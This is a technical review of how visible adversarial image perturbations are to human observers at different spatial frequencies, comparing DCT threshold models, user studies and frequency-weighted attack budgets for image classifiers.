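A low-frequency perturbation can have as much energy as the cap allows, since a uniform shift of ε has an RMS change of ε. But a strictly low-frequency perturbation usually has less energy than an unrestricted one at the same cap, because it can't have sharp edges. For example, the main sine wave in a square wave is 1.27 times as tall as the square wave itself, so an attacker who filters out the higher frequencies exceeds the cap by 27% and has to shrink the result. Whether the low-frequency perturbation is also harder to see depends on the visibility thresholds at each frequency.

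### Thresholds for single DCT patterns

Deng and Karam needed a threshold for each frequency in order to build their attack, and they took the luminance model of Ahumada and Peterson. The image is cut into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and each block has 64 DCT patterns. For the pattern with indices k₁ and k₂, the threshold coefficient is

$$t(k_1, k_2) = \frac{M \, T(k_1, k_2)}{2\, s_{k_1} s_{k_2} (L_{\max} - L_{\min})}$$

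T is the luminance change at threshold, M is 255, the s terms are the DCT scaling factors, and L_max and L_min are the brightest and darkest light the screen can give. The fraction converts light into grey levels and then into a coefficient. The luminance threshold follows a parabola on logarithmic axes:

$$\log_{10} T = \log_{10} \frac{T_{\min}}{r + (1 - r)\cos^2\theta} + K\,(\log_{10} f - \log_{10} f_{\min})^2$$

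Here f is the pattern's frequency in cycles per degree, f_min is the frequency people see best, T_min is the threshold there, and K sets how steeply the threshold rises on either side. The θ term covers patterns that vary in both directions. Such a pattern is the sum of two gratings at different angles, which the eye combines imperfectly, so the threshold rises by a factor of up to 1/r, or 1.43 when r = 0.7.

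Deng and Karam assume a viewer 60 cm from a screen with 80 pixels per inch, which gives 33 pixels per degree. The screen's brightness runs from 0 to 175 cd/m², and the background is mid-grey, at about 88 cd/m². Under these conditions the best-seen frequency is 5.4 cycles per degree, and the threshold there is about 1.1% of the background. Their attack multiplies every threshold by 2, and they print the table in that form (rounded here to one decimal place):

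| k₁ \ k₂ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 34.6 | 24.5 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 9.5 | 12.8 | 17.8 | 25.2 |
| **1** | 24.5 | 12.5 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 13.4 | 18.7 |
| **2** | 8.4 | 6.9 | 7.8 | 8.2 | 9.5 | 12.0 | 15.8 | 21.4 |
| **3** | 7.8 | 6.3 | 8.2 | 10.3 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 19.9 | 26.2 |
| **4** | 9.5 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 12.5 | 16.0 | 20.3 | 25.8 | 33.2 |
| **5** | 12.8 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 15.5 | 20.3 | 26.1 | 33.3 | 42.4 |
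| **6** | 17.8 | 13.4 | 15.8 | 19.9 | 25.8 | 33.3 | 42.6 | 54.2 |
| **7** | 25.2 | 18.7 | 21.4 | 26.2 | 33.2 | 42.4 | 54.2 | 68.8 |

Because the DCT preserves the L2 norm, these thresholds are directly comparable in L2 norm. The lowest is 6.32, for the (1,3) pattern at about 6.5 cycles per degree. The threshold is 68.78 for the finest pattern, (7,7), and 34.61 for the constant pattern, (0,0). At the same L2 norm, the (1,3) pattern's ratio of amplitude to threshold is therefore about 11 times that of the finest pattern and 5.5 times that of the constant one.

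Visibility peaks some way above the lowest frequencies. The (0,1) pattern, at 2.1 cycles per degree, has nearly the same threshold as the (0,7) pattern, at 14.4. An attacker with an L2 budget could hide a perturbation about equally well in either pattern.

Real perturbations mix many patterns. Watson (1993), in *DCT quantization matrices visually optimized for individual images*, gives a rule for combining them. He divides each coefficient D by its threshold t and pools the results:

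$$P = \Big(\sum_k |D_k / t_k|^{\beta}\Big)^{1/\beta}$$

Experiments on combined gratings suggest a β of about 4, which gives the most visible patterns most of the weight. Deng and Karam group the patterns by k₁ + k₂. The ten with a sum of 3 or less are low-frequency, the ten with a sum of 11 or more are high-frequency, and the 44 in between are middle-frequency. If a perturbation with a fixed L2 norm is spread evenly over one band, then by Watson's rule it is about 1.7 times as visible in the low band as in the middle band, and 4.5 times as visible as in the high band. The low band here reaches 6.2 cycles per degree, so it includes some of the patterns that people see best.

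These ratios depend on which measurements the model is fitted to. Deng and Karam use the fit to DCT patterns on a computer display. With the constants that Ahumada and Peterson fitted to the older grating measurements, the ratio between the (1,3) pattern and the finest one falls from 11 to about 4, and the ratio between the (1,3) pattern and the constant one falls from 5.5 to about 3, but the order of the patterns stays the same.

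### Thresholds in grey levels

Multiplying each threshold coefficient by its pattern's scaling factors gives the pattern's peak change in grey levels, which can be compared with an L-infinity cap. Halving the printed table to undo Deng and Karam's multiplier gives thresholds of about 0.7 grey levels for the (0,3) pattern, 2.2 for the constant pattern and 8.6 for the finest. The last three columns below show how many times its threshold each pattern reaches when its peak change equals the cap.

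| Pattern | Cycles per degree | Peak change at threshold (grey levels) | Cap of 4 | Cap of 8 | Cap of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), constant | 0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| (0,3) | 6.2 | 0.7 | 5.8 | 12 | 23 |
| (0,7) | 14.4 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| (7,7), finest | 20.4 | 8.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

At a cap of 8 grey levels, the model puts the finest pattern just below threshold and the (0,3) pattern at twelve times threshold. Even at 4 grey levels, the (0,3) pattern is well above threshold on a plain background. But differences in apparent contrast shrink well above threshold, so a pattern at 23 times threshold doesn't look three times as strong as one at 7 times.

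The absolute numbers could all be off by a factor of 2. Deng and Karam's formula is right to divide by 2 if T measures the luminance change from trough to peak, as the abstract of Ahumada and Peterson's paper suggests. But the body of that paper treats T as the amplitude, measured from the mean to the peak, and Ahumada, Watson and Peterson define it that way in their 1993 revision of the model. In that case, the unhalved table gives the true thresholds, every multiple in the last three columns halves, and the finest pattern stays just below threshold even at a cap of 16. However, the formula also assumes a screen whose light output is proportional to pixel value. On an ordinary monitor, one grey level near mid-grey changes the light by about 1.7% rather than 0.8%, which lowers the thresholds by roughly a factor of 2. The halved table is therefore a reasonable estimate for an ordinary monitor,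 and the ratios between patterns don't depend on the factor.

A smooth perturbation can have less energy than a noisy one at the same cap and still be easier to see. A random perturbation of +16 and −16 grey levels spreads its energy evenly over the 64 frequency patterns in each block, so a typical coefficient is about 16, and by Watson's rule the whole perturbation is roughly 12 times threshold. A (0,3) wave that peaks at 16 grey levels has half the energy but is 23 times threshold, because all its energy is near the frequency that people see best.

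Not every smooth pattern has this advantage. A (0,1) wave at the same cap reaches only about 7 times threshold, less than the random pattern. The (0,3) wave repeats about every five pixels, so it is smooth only compared with pixel noise.

### Limits of the one-pattern thresholds

The table describes one pattern in one block, seen by an average observer on a plain grey background. The observers whose data the model is based on varied slightly more than those in the ModelFest data. One standard deviation among them was a factor of about 1.6 for red and green patterns and 2 for blue.

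A perturbation also covers far more than one block. In *The Visibility of DCT Quantization Noise*, Peterson, Ahumada and Watson repeated a pattern over 1, 9 or 36 blocks and asked observers which of two time intervals contained it. When there was more than one block, each had a random strength. The threshold, measured as the average strength of the blocks, was about 2.7 times lower for 36 blocks than for 1. Watson's rule with β = 4 predicts a factor of 2.4. In *JPEG2000 Encoding With Perceptual Distortion Control*, Liu, Karam and Watson (2006) pool errors only within the 2 degrees of the image that an observer sees most sharply at one time. At 33 pixels per degree, that region holds about 68 blocks, and the same rule gives a factor of 2.9.

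For a perturbation that covers the whole image, the thresholds are therefore about a third of those in the table, low enough that the finest pattern is above threshold at a cap of 8 grey levels. The ratios between patterns don't change if pooling works equally well at all frequencies, as the rule assumes.

Masking does change them. In Watson's model, a coefficient c that is already in the image raises the threshold for a change to that coefficient:

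$$m = \max\left(t,\; |c|^{w}\, t^{1-w}\right)$$

Watson takes 0.7 as a typical value for the masking exponent w. For a textured block with a coefficient of 100 at (0,3) and 5 at (7,7), the halved table gives thresholds of 3.9 and 34.4. Masking raises the first to about 38 and leaves the second unchanged, so a ninefold difference in visibility nearly disappears.

The result is sensitive to w, however. In *DCT Basis Function Visibility* (1994), Watson, Solomon and colleagues measured masking in a single observer and fitted a w of about 0.4, at which the (0,3) pattern would still be 2.4 times as visible as the finest one. They also found that patterns mask others of nearby frequency, as Legge did with gratings. Photographs usually have their largest coefficients at low frequencies, so masking tends to narrow the visibility gap between smooth and fine perturbations wherever there is texture.

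Visibility also depends on brightness. Watson estimates that thresholds within one image can vary by a factor of about 3 with the brightness of the block, whereas Deng and Karam use the mid-grey value everywhere. *Towards Top-Down Just Noticeable Difference Estimation of Natural Images* (2021) describes how later models combine the sensitivity curve with correction factors for such effects.

The entry for the constant pattern is the least well supported because it is a convention. Ahumada and Peterson fitted their parabola only to frequencies above 1 cycle per degree and warn that it isn't valid at low ones. For the constant pattern, they suggest using the smaller of the luminance thresholds at (0,1) and (1,0), which they regard as conservative. In their 1993 revision, Ahumada and colleagues kept the threshold flat at all frequencies below the sensitivity peak. They knew that real sensitivity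 falls there, but they wanted to make sure that no new artefacts would appear when a viewer moved back. Applied to Deng and Karam's numbers, the flat curve cuts the constant pattern's entry from 34.6 to 10.8. At equal L2 norm, the constant pattern would then be about 6 times as far above threshold as the finest pattern, instead of twice as far. The comparison between bands changes little, with the low band becoming 5.1 times as visible as the high band, up from 4.5.

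Watson and colleagues measured the constant pattern, and for the one observer in their masking experiment it had the lowest threshold of the four patterns tested. Its threshold was 1.4 to 1.9 times lower than that of the (0,3) pattern in peak contrast, depending on the fitted model. Deng and Karam's table has it about 3 times higher. But a single constant block on a grey screen is a small square with sharp, easily visible edges. Those edges mostly vanish if neighbouring blocks shift by nearly the same amount, as in a smooth perturbation, so the measurement by Watson and colleagues probably overstates how visible a smooth perturbation is.

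An 8 by 8 block has no patterns between the constant one and the next lowest in frequency, at 2.1 cycles per degree. A smooth wave of 1 cycle per degree completes only a quarter of a cycle in each block, so about four fifths of its energy goes into the constant coefficients, for which the table uses the borrowed threshold. At Deng and Karam's viewing distance, Sharma and colleagues' tightest mask (n = 32) and Guo and colleagues' mask with r = 1/8 both lie almost entirely in this gap.

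Deng and Karam remark that people easily see the low-frequency perturbations of both groups even at a small norm. Their table supports this for a mask with n = 128, which reaches 7 cycles per degree. Whether it holds for the two tighter masks depends on a threshold that nobody measured under those conditions. Measuring it requires showing perturbed photographs to observers.

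## What people see at a given norm

Most published judgments about the visibility of adversarial perturbations come from researchers looking at their own example images. The best-known judgment about low-frequency perturbations is one of these.

### Four masks and a cap of 16 grey levels

Sharma and colleagues were studying why low-frequency attacks work when the question of visibility came up. Restricting an attack to low frequencies might help because it leaves fewer coefficients to search over, or because classifiers are particularly weak at low frequencies. To tell these explanations apart, they made four masks for the DCT table of a 299×299-pixel image, all keeping the same number of coefficients (n², with n at 256, 128, 64 or 32). The low mask keeps the lowest frequencies, and the high mask keeps the border of highest frequencies. The middle mask removes equal numbers of coefficients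 from the low and high ends, and the random mask keeps randomly chosen rows and columns. If only the number of coefficients mattered, all four masks would work about equally well.

The attack takes one or ten steps. At each step it calculates how to change each pixel value to raise the classifier's loss, averages this with earlier steps, and moves the values up or down by a fixed amount. The mask filters the perturbation at every step and again at the end. The tests used 1,000 images, with a cap of 32/255 for targeted attacks and 16/255 for untargeted attacks. The lower cap was the limit in a 2017 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

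The low mask beat the other three in every setting, so low frequencies matter in themselves. Against an undefended classifier, an unrestricted attack did better than the low mask. Against an adversarially trained classifier, one whose training data included attacked images, the low mask did better when the attacker had only one step or aimed at a particular label. When the attacker had ten steps and any wrong label counted, the unrestricted attack did about as well.

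The low mask's advantage was larger against the four best defences from the competition. These clean up an image, for example by denoising it or resizing it at random, before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier. The winning defence added no protection against low-frequency perturbations beyond what the classifier already had. Sharma and colleagues suggest that such perturbations may be inherently hard to defend against, or that adversarial training may rarely produce them, and leave the question to further work. They give the ImageNet success rates only as plots and heat maps, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size.

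The advantage of low-frequency attacks vanished on CIFAR-10. At a cap of 8/255, an attack with full access to an adversarially trained model and no frequency restriction succeeded on 54.6% of images. Keeping only the lowest 16 by 16 frequency coefficients cut that to 46.4%, and keeping only the lowest 4 by 4 cut it to 26.5%. The model misclassified 12.9% of images with no attack. The result is less surprising given the image size. A 32-pixel image holds at most 16 cycles from side to side, which is also the limit of the n = 32 mask on a 299-pixel ImageNet image, so every frequency in a CIFAR-10 image would count as low on ImageNet.

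Based on their example images, Sharma and colleagues call unrestricted perturbations imperceptible at caps of both 16/255 and 32/255, and low-frequency ones with n of 128 or less perceptible at 16/255. They did not test visibility with observers. They also do not say how visible perturbations made with the high mask are, so they compare the visibility of low-frequency perturbations only with that of unrestricted ones.

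The low-frequency and unrestricted perturbations probably had similar norms. Each step changes every value by the same amount, so the values end up near the cap whether the pattern is smooth or noisy. The final masking sets DCT coefficients to zero, which can only lower the L2 norm, though it can push single values past the cap where it smooths a sharp edge. The low-frequency perturbations may therefore have had a slightly smaller RMS change than the unrestricted ones and still looked worse to the people who made them.

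This is some evidence that low-frequency changes are easier to see at equal norm, at least when the mask includes the frequencies people see best. But it comes from a handful of images and from viewers who knew which image was which. The same paper proposes that, if low-frequency perturbations are visible and the rest are not, a classifier that relied only on low frequencies would resist every invisible perturbation without adversarial training. The proposal works only if unrestricted perturbations at 16/255 are invisible, and observers have since tested whether they are.

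### Raising the strength until the change shows

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, asked whether any norm of the pixel changes matches what people notice. Of the 32 papers they surveyed, 27 used such norms. Half of those did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed, without giving evidence, that the norms matched human perception well.

In the experiment, participants set their own visibility thresholds. In each trial, they saw a 299 by 299 pixel photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a hidden perturbation step by step. They submitted the image when it first looked different from the original, which they had to remember, although they could step back to the start to see it again. There were ten kinds of perturbation for each photograph, making 30 trials, plus four check trials in which heavy noise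 appeared suddenly at the twentieth step.

Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept only the 42 who stopped within two steps of the right point on all four checks. This filter favours careful observers, so casual viewers would probably have higher thresholds.

Two of the ten perturbations came from standard attacks on a classifier, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM, a single step) and projected gradient descent (PGD, many small steps). Both produce unrestricted noise. The other eight moved chosen pixel values towards mid-grey by the same number of grey levels. They ranged from changing a single red value to changing all 268,203 values in the image.

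On the macaw, the median observer noticed the PGD noise at an L2 norm of about 1,049, but noticed the shift of the whole image only at about 4,402. Dividing by the square root of 268,203, the number of values in the image, gives RMS changes of 2.0 and 8.5 grey levels. The ordering was similar on the panda, where the median threshold was an average change of 4.0 grey levels per value for FGSM (an L1 norm of 1,068,581) and 9.5 for the whole-image shift.

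The whole-image shift was the broadest of the ten changes, and people needed two to four times as much of it before they noticed. This appears to contradict the view that low-frequency perturbations are easier to see.

Other comparisons in the experiment hold the norm constant by design. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values on the cat photograph, either scattered at random or placed around the eyes. At equal strength the two changes have the same norm, whichever norm is used, but the median threshold was 62 grey levels for the scattered dots and 37 for the eyes. On the panda, changing 288 scattered red values took 57.5 grey levels to notice, but changing all three colours of 96 scattered pixels took only 31. Visibility therefore depends on where a change falls and which colours it affects, as well as how quickly it varies.

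The visibility threshold fell with area about as much as grating experiments suggest. On the cat, the median threshold was 35 grey levels for a block of 8 by 12 pixels in the centre and 12 for a square of 101 by 101 pixels. The square is about 106 times as large, and its threshold was 2.9 times lower. The fourth-root rule that Baldwin and Meese found for gratings predicts 3.2.

Among the measures tested, the norm with exponent 3 fitted the thresholds best, ahead of the usual L1, L2 and L-infinity norms, but it still left a good deal of variation unexplained. No pixel norm can capture spatial frequency, because its value does not depend on where in the image the changes fall. Scattering the pixels of a smooth blotch across the image would turn it into fine noise without changing any pixel norm.

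### Why the whole-image shift proves little about frequency

The shift moves every value towards the middle of the scale. With strength a, a value x becomes

$$x' = \begin{cases} x + a & \text{if } x < 128 \\ x - a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Dark areas get lighter and light areas get darker, so the picture loses contrast. At the macaw's threshold of 8.5, a highlight of 190 next to a shadow of 60 becomes 181.5 next to 68.5, which shrinks the difference between them by 13%. The rule applies to each colour channel separately, so strong colours also become a little duller. People probably notice a slight loss of contrast less readily than a blotch of the same strength in an empty sky.

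The shift is a two-level copy of the photograph, so it contains many frequencies, not only low ones. It jumps from +a to −a wherever the photograph crosses mid-grey, and these jumps are sharp edges. At a = 8, neighbouring values of 127 and 128 become 135 and 120. Most of the jumps fall on edges that the photograph already has, which helps to hide them, but in a smooth gradient they could create a visible contour.

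On the panda image, the median threshold for noticing a shift was 6 grey levels when only a central square of 101 by 101 pixels was shifted, and 9.5 when the entire image was. Yet judged by a norm, the smaller change should be less noticeable at any given strength. Sen and colleagues suspect that people noticed the square by its border, which stood out against the black-and-white animal. If they are right, sharp borders are part of why blocky changes are visible, and a blotch that fades out gradually would be harder to see than the square.

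The method of adjustment has its own biases. People decide for themselves what counts as just noticeable, as they did in Campbell and Robson's experiments. Pressing the key replaces one image with the next in the same place, which makes smooth changes easier to notice than in a side-by-side comparison. This should have helped observers notice the shift, but they still noticed it later than the noise. Sen and colleagues also could not control the viewing distance or the screen, so the frequencies each person saw are unknown.

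The experiment therefore shows that the norm at which people notice a perturbation can vary widely from one perturbation to another. It doesn't show that low-frequency perturbations are harder to see, because none of the ten perturbations was limited to a frequency band.

### Unrestricted noise at 4 to 16 grey levels

The noise thresholds are easier to interpret because the FGSM changes nearly every value by the same amount. The panda threshold of 4.0 grey levels is therefore both the RMS change and roughly the L-infinity norm. Half of these observers noticed unrestricted noise at or below a cap of about 4/255 when they could compare the image with the original.

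This agrees fairly well with the survey of bird photographs by Redgrave and Czajka, where people also began to spot most perturbed images at 4/255. They conclude that a budget of 8/255 may already allow adversarial examples that are too easy to notice. The instructions showed participants a clean image next to a perturbed one at 8/255 and another pair at 1/255, which gave them an advantage over a casual viewer.

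*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* tested volunteers on pairs of face photographs. They failed to spot the change at 4/255, but at 16/255 they picked out the perturbed photograph 88.3% of the time and agreed closely with one another. The good score at 16/255 is expected, since faces have large smooth areas that hide little. The failure at 4/255 is harder to explain. The attack works through the internal representation of an image generator, and its noise may have had a different pattern from that of ordinary attacks.

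*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* reports the lowest detection rates, 42% at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. Participants were also less accurate on clean images in the 8/255 test, so some of their correct detections were probably guesses. When participants compared four attacks at the same cap, the attack used in that test was one of the two they picked least often.

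Some researchers no longer claim that perturbations are invisible, even at much smaller budgets. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) uses a cap of 8/255 and describes the perturbation as perceptible on a minority of images on close inspection. This is again the authors' judgement. They compare the change with cropping two pixels from the image and resizing it, which scores about the same on LPIPS, a learned distance between images computed from a neural network's internal activations.

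### A mostly low-frequency attack in front of eight people

One recent study, *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026), did show observers perturbations that are mostly low-frequency. The attack uses the encoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to compress a photograph into a small code. It then adjusts the code, rather than the pixels, until the decoded image fools a classifier. The decoder turns small changes in the code into smooth, coherent changes in the picture. On 100 images, the energy of its perturbations was more concentrated at low frequencies than that of any of the seven attacks it was compared with.

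Eight participants saw one image at a time and said whether it was original or modified. The set contained 50 original images and 50 modified by each of four attacks. P2FA and GI-FGSM are pixel attacks, while DiffAttack uses a diffusion model, the same type of image generator as Stable Diffusion.

Shaar and colleagues do not match the norms, but they report the average peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of each attack, which converts directly into an RMS change:

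$$\text{RMS} = \frac{255}{10^{\,\text{PSNR}/20}}$$

The table gives typical values for attacks built on the ResNet-50 classifier. The paper doesn't specify which classifier was used to build the images in the user study, so it may have been a different one.

| Images | PSNR (dB) | RMS change (grey levels) | Judged modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 0 | 8.5% |
| P2FA | 26.92 | 11.5 | 88.5% |
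| GI-FGSM | 25.86 | 13.0 | 80.8% |
| DiffAttack | 23.31 | 17.4 | 43.0% |
| Latent Transfer Attack | 22.26 | 19.7 | 81.0% |

The low-frequency attack had about one and a half times the RMS change of GI-FGSM, and people flagged the two almost equally often. For attacks built on a different classifier, VGG-16, the gap in RMS change was wider, at 29 grey levels for the low-frequency attack and 13 for GI-FGSM. These results suggest that people are less sensitive to low-frequency changes per unit of norm.

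There is good reason to doubt that reading, because the results are close to the ceiling. Under the usual statistical model of yes/no judgements, which corrects for how readily people say "modified", the rates for the Latent Transfer Attack and GI-FGSM both correspond to about 94% correct in a forced choice between two images, far above the 75% threshold. Similar scores at that level are weak evidence about which perturbation people would notice first as the strength increased.

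Much of the norm may also come from the encoder and decoder rather than the attack. Passing a photograph through them with no attack gives a PSNR of 25.98 dB, or an RMS change of about 13 grey levels. Compression of this kind tends to lose fine detail, and texture hides the loss. If this reconstruction error and the adversarial change are unrelated, the error accounts for about 40% of the total perturbation's energy. The adversarial change alone would then have an RMS of about 15 grey levels, only slightly more than that of GI-FGSM.

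The attack in this paper penalizes changes above its budget of 16/255 but still allows them. The RMS change cannot exceed the L-infinity norm, so an average RMS of nearly 20 means that many images exceeded the budget. When Shaar and colleagues varied the budget from 4/255 to 32/255, the average success rate stayed between 89.5% and 89.9%, which suggests that the penalty did little to restrain the attack.

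DiffAttack had a larger RMS change than either pixel attack, but participants flagged it about half as often. Like the Latent Transfer Attack, it follows the content of the image, but it was also designed to look natural. Shaar and colleagues call their user study a directional signal because of its small size.

### Rival claims about what is invisible

Other papers claim that perturbations at one end of the frequency range are hidden, but did not show anyone the images. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how data affects robustness, repeats the claim that people can't see high-frequency components. That is too strong, because a fine pattern becomes visible with enough contrast, and observers in a study by Sen and colleagues noticed unrestricted noise of a few grey levels.

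*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) disputes earlier claims that low-frequency perturbations are visible, reporting that people can't see them on larger datasets. Its experiments restrict the attack to one sixteenth of the spectrum at a time. If the lowest band covers the lowest sixteenth along each axis, it ends at about 1 cycle per degree for a viewer at 33 pixels per degree. The n = 128 mask of Sharma and colleagues reaches 7 cycles per degree. Both findings could be right, because the perturbations called low-frequency cover such different ranges.

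Two papers on protecting photographs from face-swapping software also disagree. In *Disruptive Attacks on Face Swapping via Low-Frequency Perceptual Perturbations*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that pixel-space changes damage fine detail, where viewers may notice them, while low-frequency changes look more natural. However, they take the low-frequency part of a neural network's features, not of the image itself.

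Their evidence is PSNR and SSIM, which measures how well local structure survives. On face photographs their method had an RMS change of about 2.9 grey levels and an SSIM of 0.940, while a rival method called CMUA had 3.0 and 0.843. The norms are nearly equal, and SSIM favours the low-frequency method. But Sen and colleagues found that SSIM didn't match their observers' thresholds either. An RMS change of 3 grey levels is also close to the level at which those observers began to notice noise, so a test with people could have favoured either method.

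*SRAP* argues against high-frequency perturbations. Its method uses singular-value decomposition to break a perturbation into simple layers, discards the weakest layers, which are mostly high-frequency, and confines the rest to the 30% of the image that matters most for recognising the face. Its photographs score better than those of five other methods on LPIPS, PSNR and SSIM, at the same cap of 12/255. But the perturbations differed in size despite the shared cap. On one set of faces, the RMS change calculated from PSNR was 3.6 grey levels for *SRAP* and between 6.1 and 9.2 for the others. A perturbation with half the RMS change would usually look better whatever its frequencies.

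*SRAP* counts a DCT pattern as high-frequency if the standard JPEG table stores it coarsely enough, which includes 41 of the 64 patterns in a block. One of them, the (2,4) pattern, is at about 9 cycles per degree for a viewer at 33 pixels per degree. By the thresholds that Deng and Karam use, this pattern is more than twice as easy to see as the smoothest wave in the table. The high frequencies that *SRAP* calls salient therefore include some of the frequencies that people see best. Noise spread evenly over all 64 patterns would have 64% of its energy in the 41 high-frequency patterns, while the paper's ordinary perturbations had 42%, so they were already smoother than plain noise.

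### The claims by RMS change

These verdicts become easier to compare when the perturbations are in order of their RMS change.

| Perturbation | RMS change (grey levels) | Who judged | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, low-frequency | about 2 | the authors | invisible |
| PGD noise on the macaw, Sen and colleagues | 2.0 | 42 observers | just noticeable |
| Low-frequency face protection, Huang and colleagues | about 2.9 | image metrics | more natural than pixel noise |
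| FGSM noise on the panda, Sen and colleagues | about 4.0 | 42 observers | just noticeable |
| Whole-image shift, Sen and colleagues | 8.5 (macaw), 9.5 (panda) | 42 observers | just noticeable |
| Low-frequency with n of 128 or less, Sharma and colleagues | up to about 16 | the authors | visible |
| Unrestricted at a cap of 16/255, Sharma and colleagues | up to 16 | the authors | invisible |
| GI-FGSM, Shaar and colleagues | about 13 | 8 observers | 81% flagged |
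| Latent Transfer Attack, Shaar and colleagues | about 20 | 8 observers | 81% flagged |

Most of the evidence contradicts the claim that unrestricted perturbations are invisible at 16/255. Pixel attacks like those in the table of Shaar and colleagues have RMS changes of 11 to 14 grey levels, roughly three to seven times the median thresholds for noise on the panda and the macaw. Volunteers shown pairs of faces at this cap were right 88.3% of the time. Only the test in which people flagged 42% of single images gives the claim some support, and it used an attack whose noise was unusually hard to notice. Sharma and colleagues also call unrestricted perturbations imperceptible at 32/255, which is even less plausible.

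Their other claim, that low-frequency perturbations are visible at this cap, is probably right for n = 128. But if the unrestricted noise was also visible, they saw only a difference of degree. That difference may reflect how people describe images. People can mistake fine noise for film grain or the effect of a poor camera, whereas smooth blotches on a face or a wall look like damage to the picture. No one has tested this explanation on these images.

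Guo and colleagues claim the reverse, that low-frequency perturbations are invisible at an RMS change of about 2 grey levels. No one has measured a threshold for their patterns, so the closest check is a rough calculation from the thresholds that Deng and Karam use, halved to suit an ordinary monitor. A perturbation with an RMS change of 2 gives each block of 8 by 8 pixels a total coefficient of 16. The calculation assumes that all of this goes into the constant pattern, which is roughly true for very smooth waves. The threshold for the constant pattern is 17.3, or 5.4 if thresholds stay flat at low frequencies, as Ahumada and colleagues assumed in 1993. Pooling over the blocks that an observer sees sharply at one time divides either threshold by 2.9. The perturbation would then be 2.7 to 8.6 times the threshold on a plain grey background.

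But photographs hide perturbations better than grey backgrounds do. The same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.5 grey levels for random noise, whereas Sen and colleagues' median observers needed 2 on the macaw and 4 on the panda, four to nine times as much. If photographs hide smooth changes to the same extent, Guo and colleagues' perturbations would be between 0.3 and 2 times the threshold. So their claim may well be true for textured photographs, and is least likely to hold for a picture with a large clear sky.

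### The experiment that is missing

A limited search found no study that measured how well people detect band-limited adversarial perturbations at matched norm. In the closest experiment, Subramanian and colleagues added noise in separate frequency bands and measured which bands interfere with recognition. That doesn't show which bands people can see, because people can easily see noise that doesn't stop them recognising an object. The noise was also random, whereas an attack shapes its perturbation to the image and the classifier.

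A detection version would show observers two copies of a photograph and ask which one is perturbed. The perturbations would come from the low, middle and high masks, all with the same RMS change, and observers would view the screen from a known distance. Above 10 grey levels RMS, observers flag most images from either kind of pixel attack, so a difference between bands would be hard to detect. The useful range is about 1 to 8 grey levels, over which observers went from missing unrestricted noise to noticing it. The n = 32 mask is especially worth testing because, from 50 cm, it ends at 1.8 cycles per degree, where the threshold models rely on guesses and papers disagree most.

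## Budgets weighted by frequency

A norm budget does not account for the elevenfold gap between the detection thresholds of the most and least visible DCT patterns. A frequency-weighted budget measures each part of a perturbation against its own threshold. Since 2020, researchers have built these thresholds, or rougher substitutes, into attacks in several ways. The choice of weights largely determines which frequencies an attack uses.

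### The weighted L2 budget and its best step

Let D_k be the change to DCT coefficient k, and t_k the smallest change to that coefficient that people notice. The weighted L2 budget is

$$\sum_k \left(\frac{D_k}{t_k}\right)^2 \le \varepsilon^2$$

If every threshold is 1, this is the ordinary L2 budget. With ε = 1, a perturbation that uses a single pattern can reach that pattern's threshold, and one that uses two patterns equally can take each to 71% of its threshold.

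The sum follows Watson's pooling rule but uses an exponent of 2 instead of 4, which makes it stricter about perturbations that spread over many patterns. With 10,000 patterns, each may reach a hundredth of its threshold under the weighted L2 budget and a tenth under Watson's rule. The exponent of 2 also gives a simple formula for the attacker's best step.

To find that step, let g_k be the rate at which the classifier's loss rises with coefficient k. (Because the DCT preserves the L2 norm, g is just the DCT of the gradient over the pixels.) A small perturbation raises the loss by about the sum of g_k D_k. Now measure every change in units of its threshold, so that z_k = D_k / t_k. The budget becomes an ordinary L2 budget on z, and the rise in loss becomes

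$$\sum_k g_k D_k = \sum_k (g_k t_k)\, z_k$$

For a fixed L2 norm of z, this sum is largest when z_k is proportional to g_k t_k. Converting z back into coefficients multiplies by the threshold a second time:

$$D_k = \varepsilon\, \frac{t_k^2\, g_k}{\sqrt{\sum_j t_j^2 g_j^2}}$$

The best step at each frequency is proportional to the gradient times the squared threshold. To first order, it raises the loss by ε times the square root of the sum, over all frequencies, of (gradient × threshold)².

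Suppose an image has only two frequency bands, and the classifier's gradient is 3 in the low band and 1 in the high band. People notice a change only once it reaches 1 in the low band or 10 in the high band. Under a plain L2 budget, the step is proportional to (3, 1), which puts 90% of the energy in the low band. Under the weighted budget, it is proportional to (3 × 1², 1 × 10²), or (3, 100), which puts nearly all the energy in the high band. The table shows both steps scaled to the threshold of visibility (ε = 1).

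| Step | Change in low band | Change in high band | Energy in high band | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best under plain L2 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 10% | 3.3 |
| Best under weighted L2 | 0.29 | 9.58 | 99.9% | 10.4 |

The weighted step does three times as much damage as the plain step when the two are equally visible. If they had equal L2 norm, the plain step would do three times as much damage, but it would be nine times as visible.

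Per unit of visibility, the attacker gains g_k t_k in band k, which is 3 in the low band and 10 in the high band. The band where a classifier is weaker therefore depends on the observers' vision as well as the classifier. If the gradient were (30, 1), the low band would be the weaker one for the same observers.

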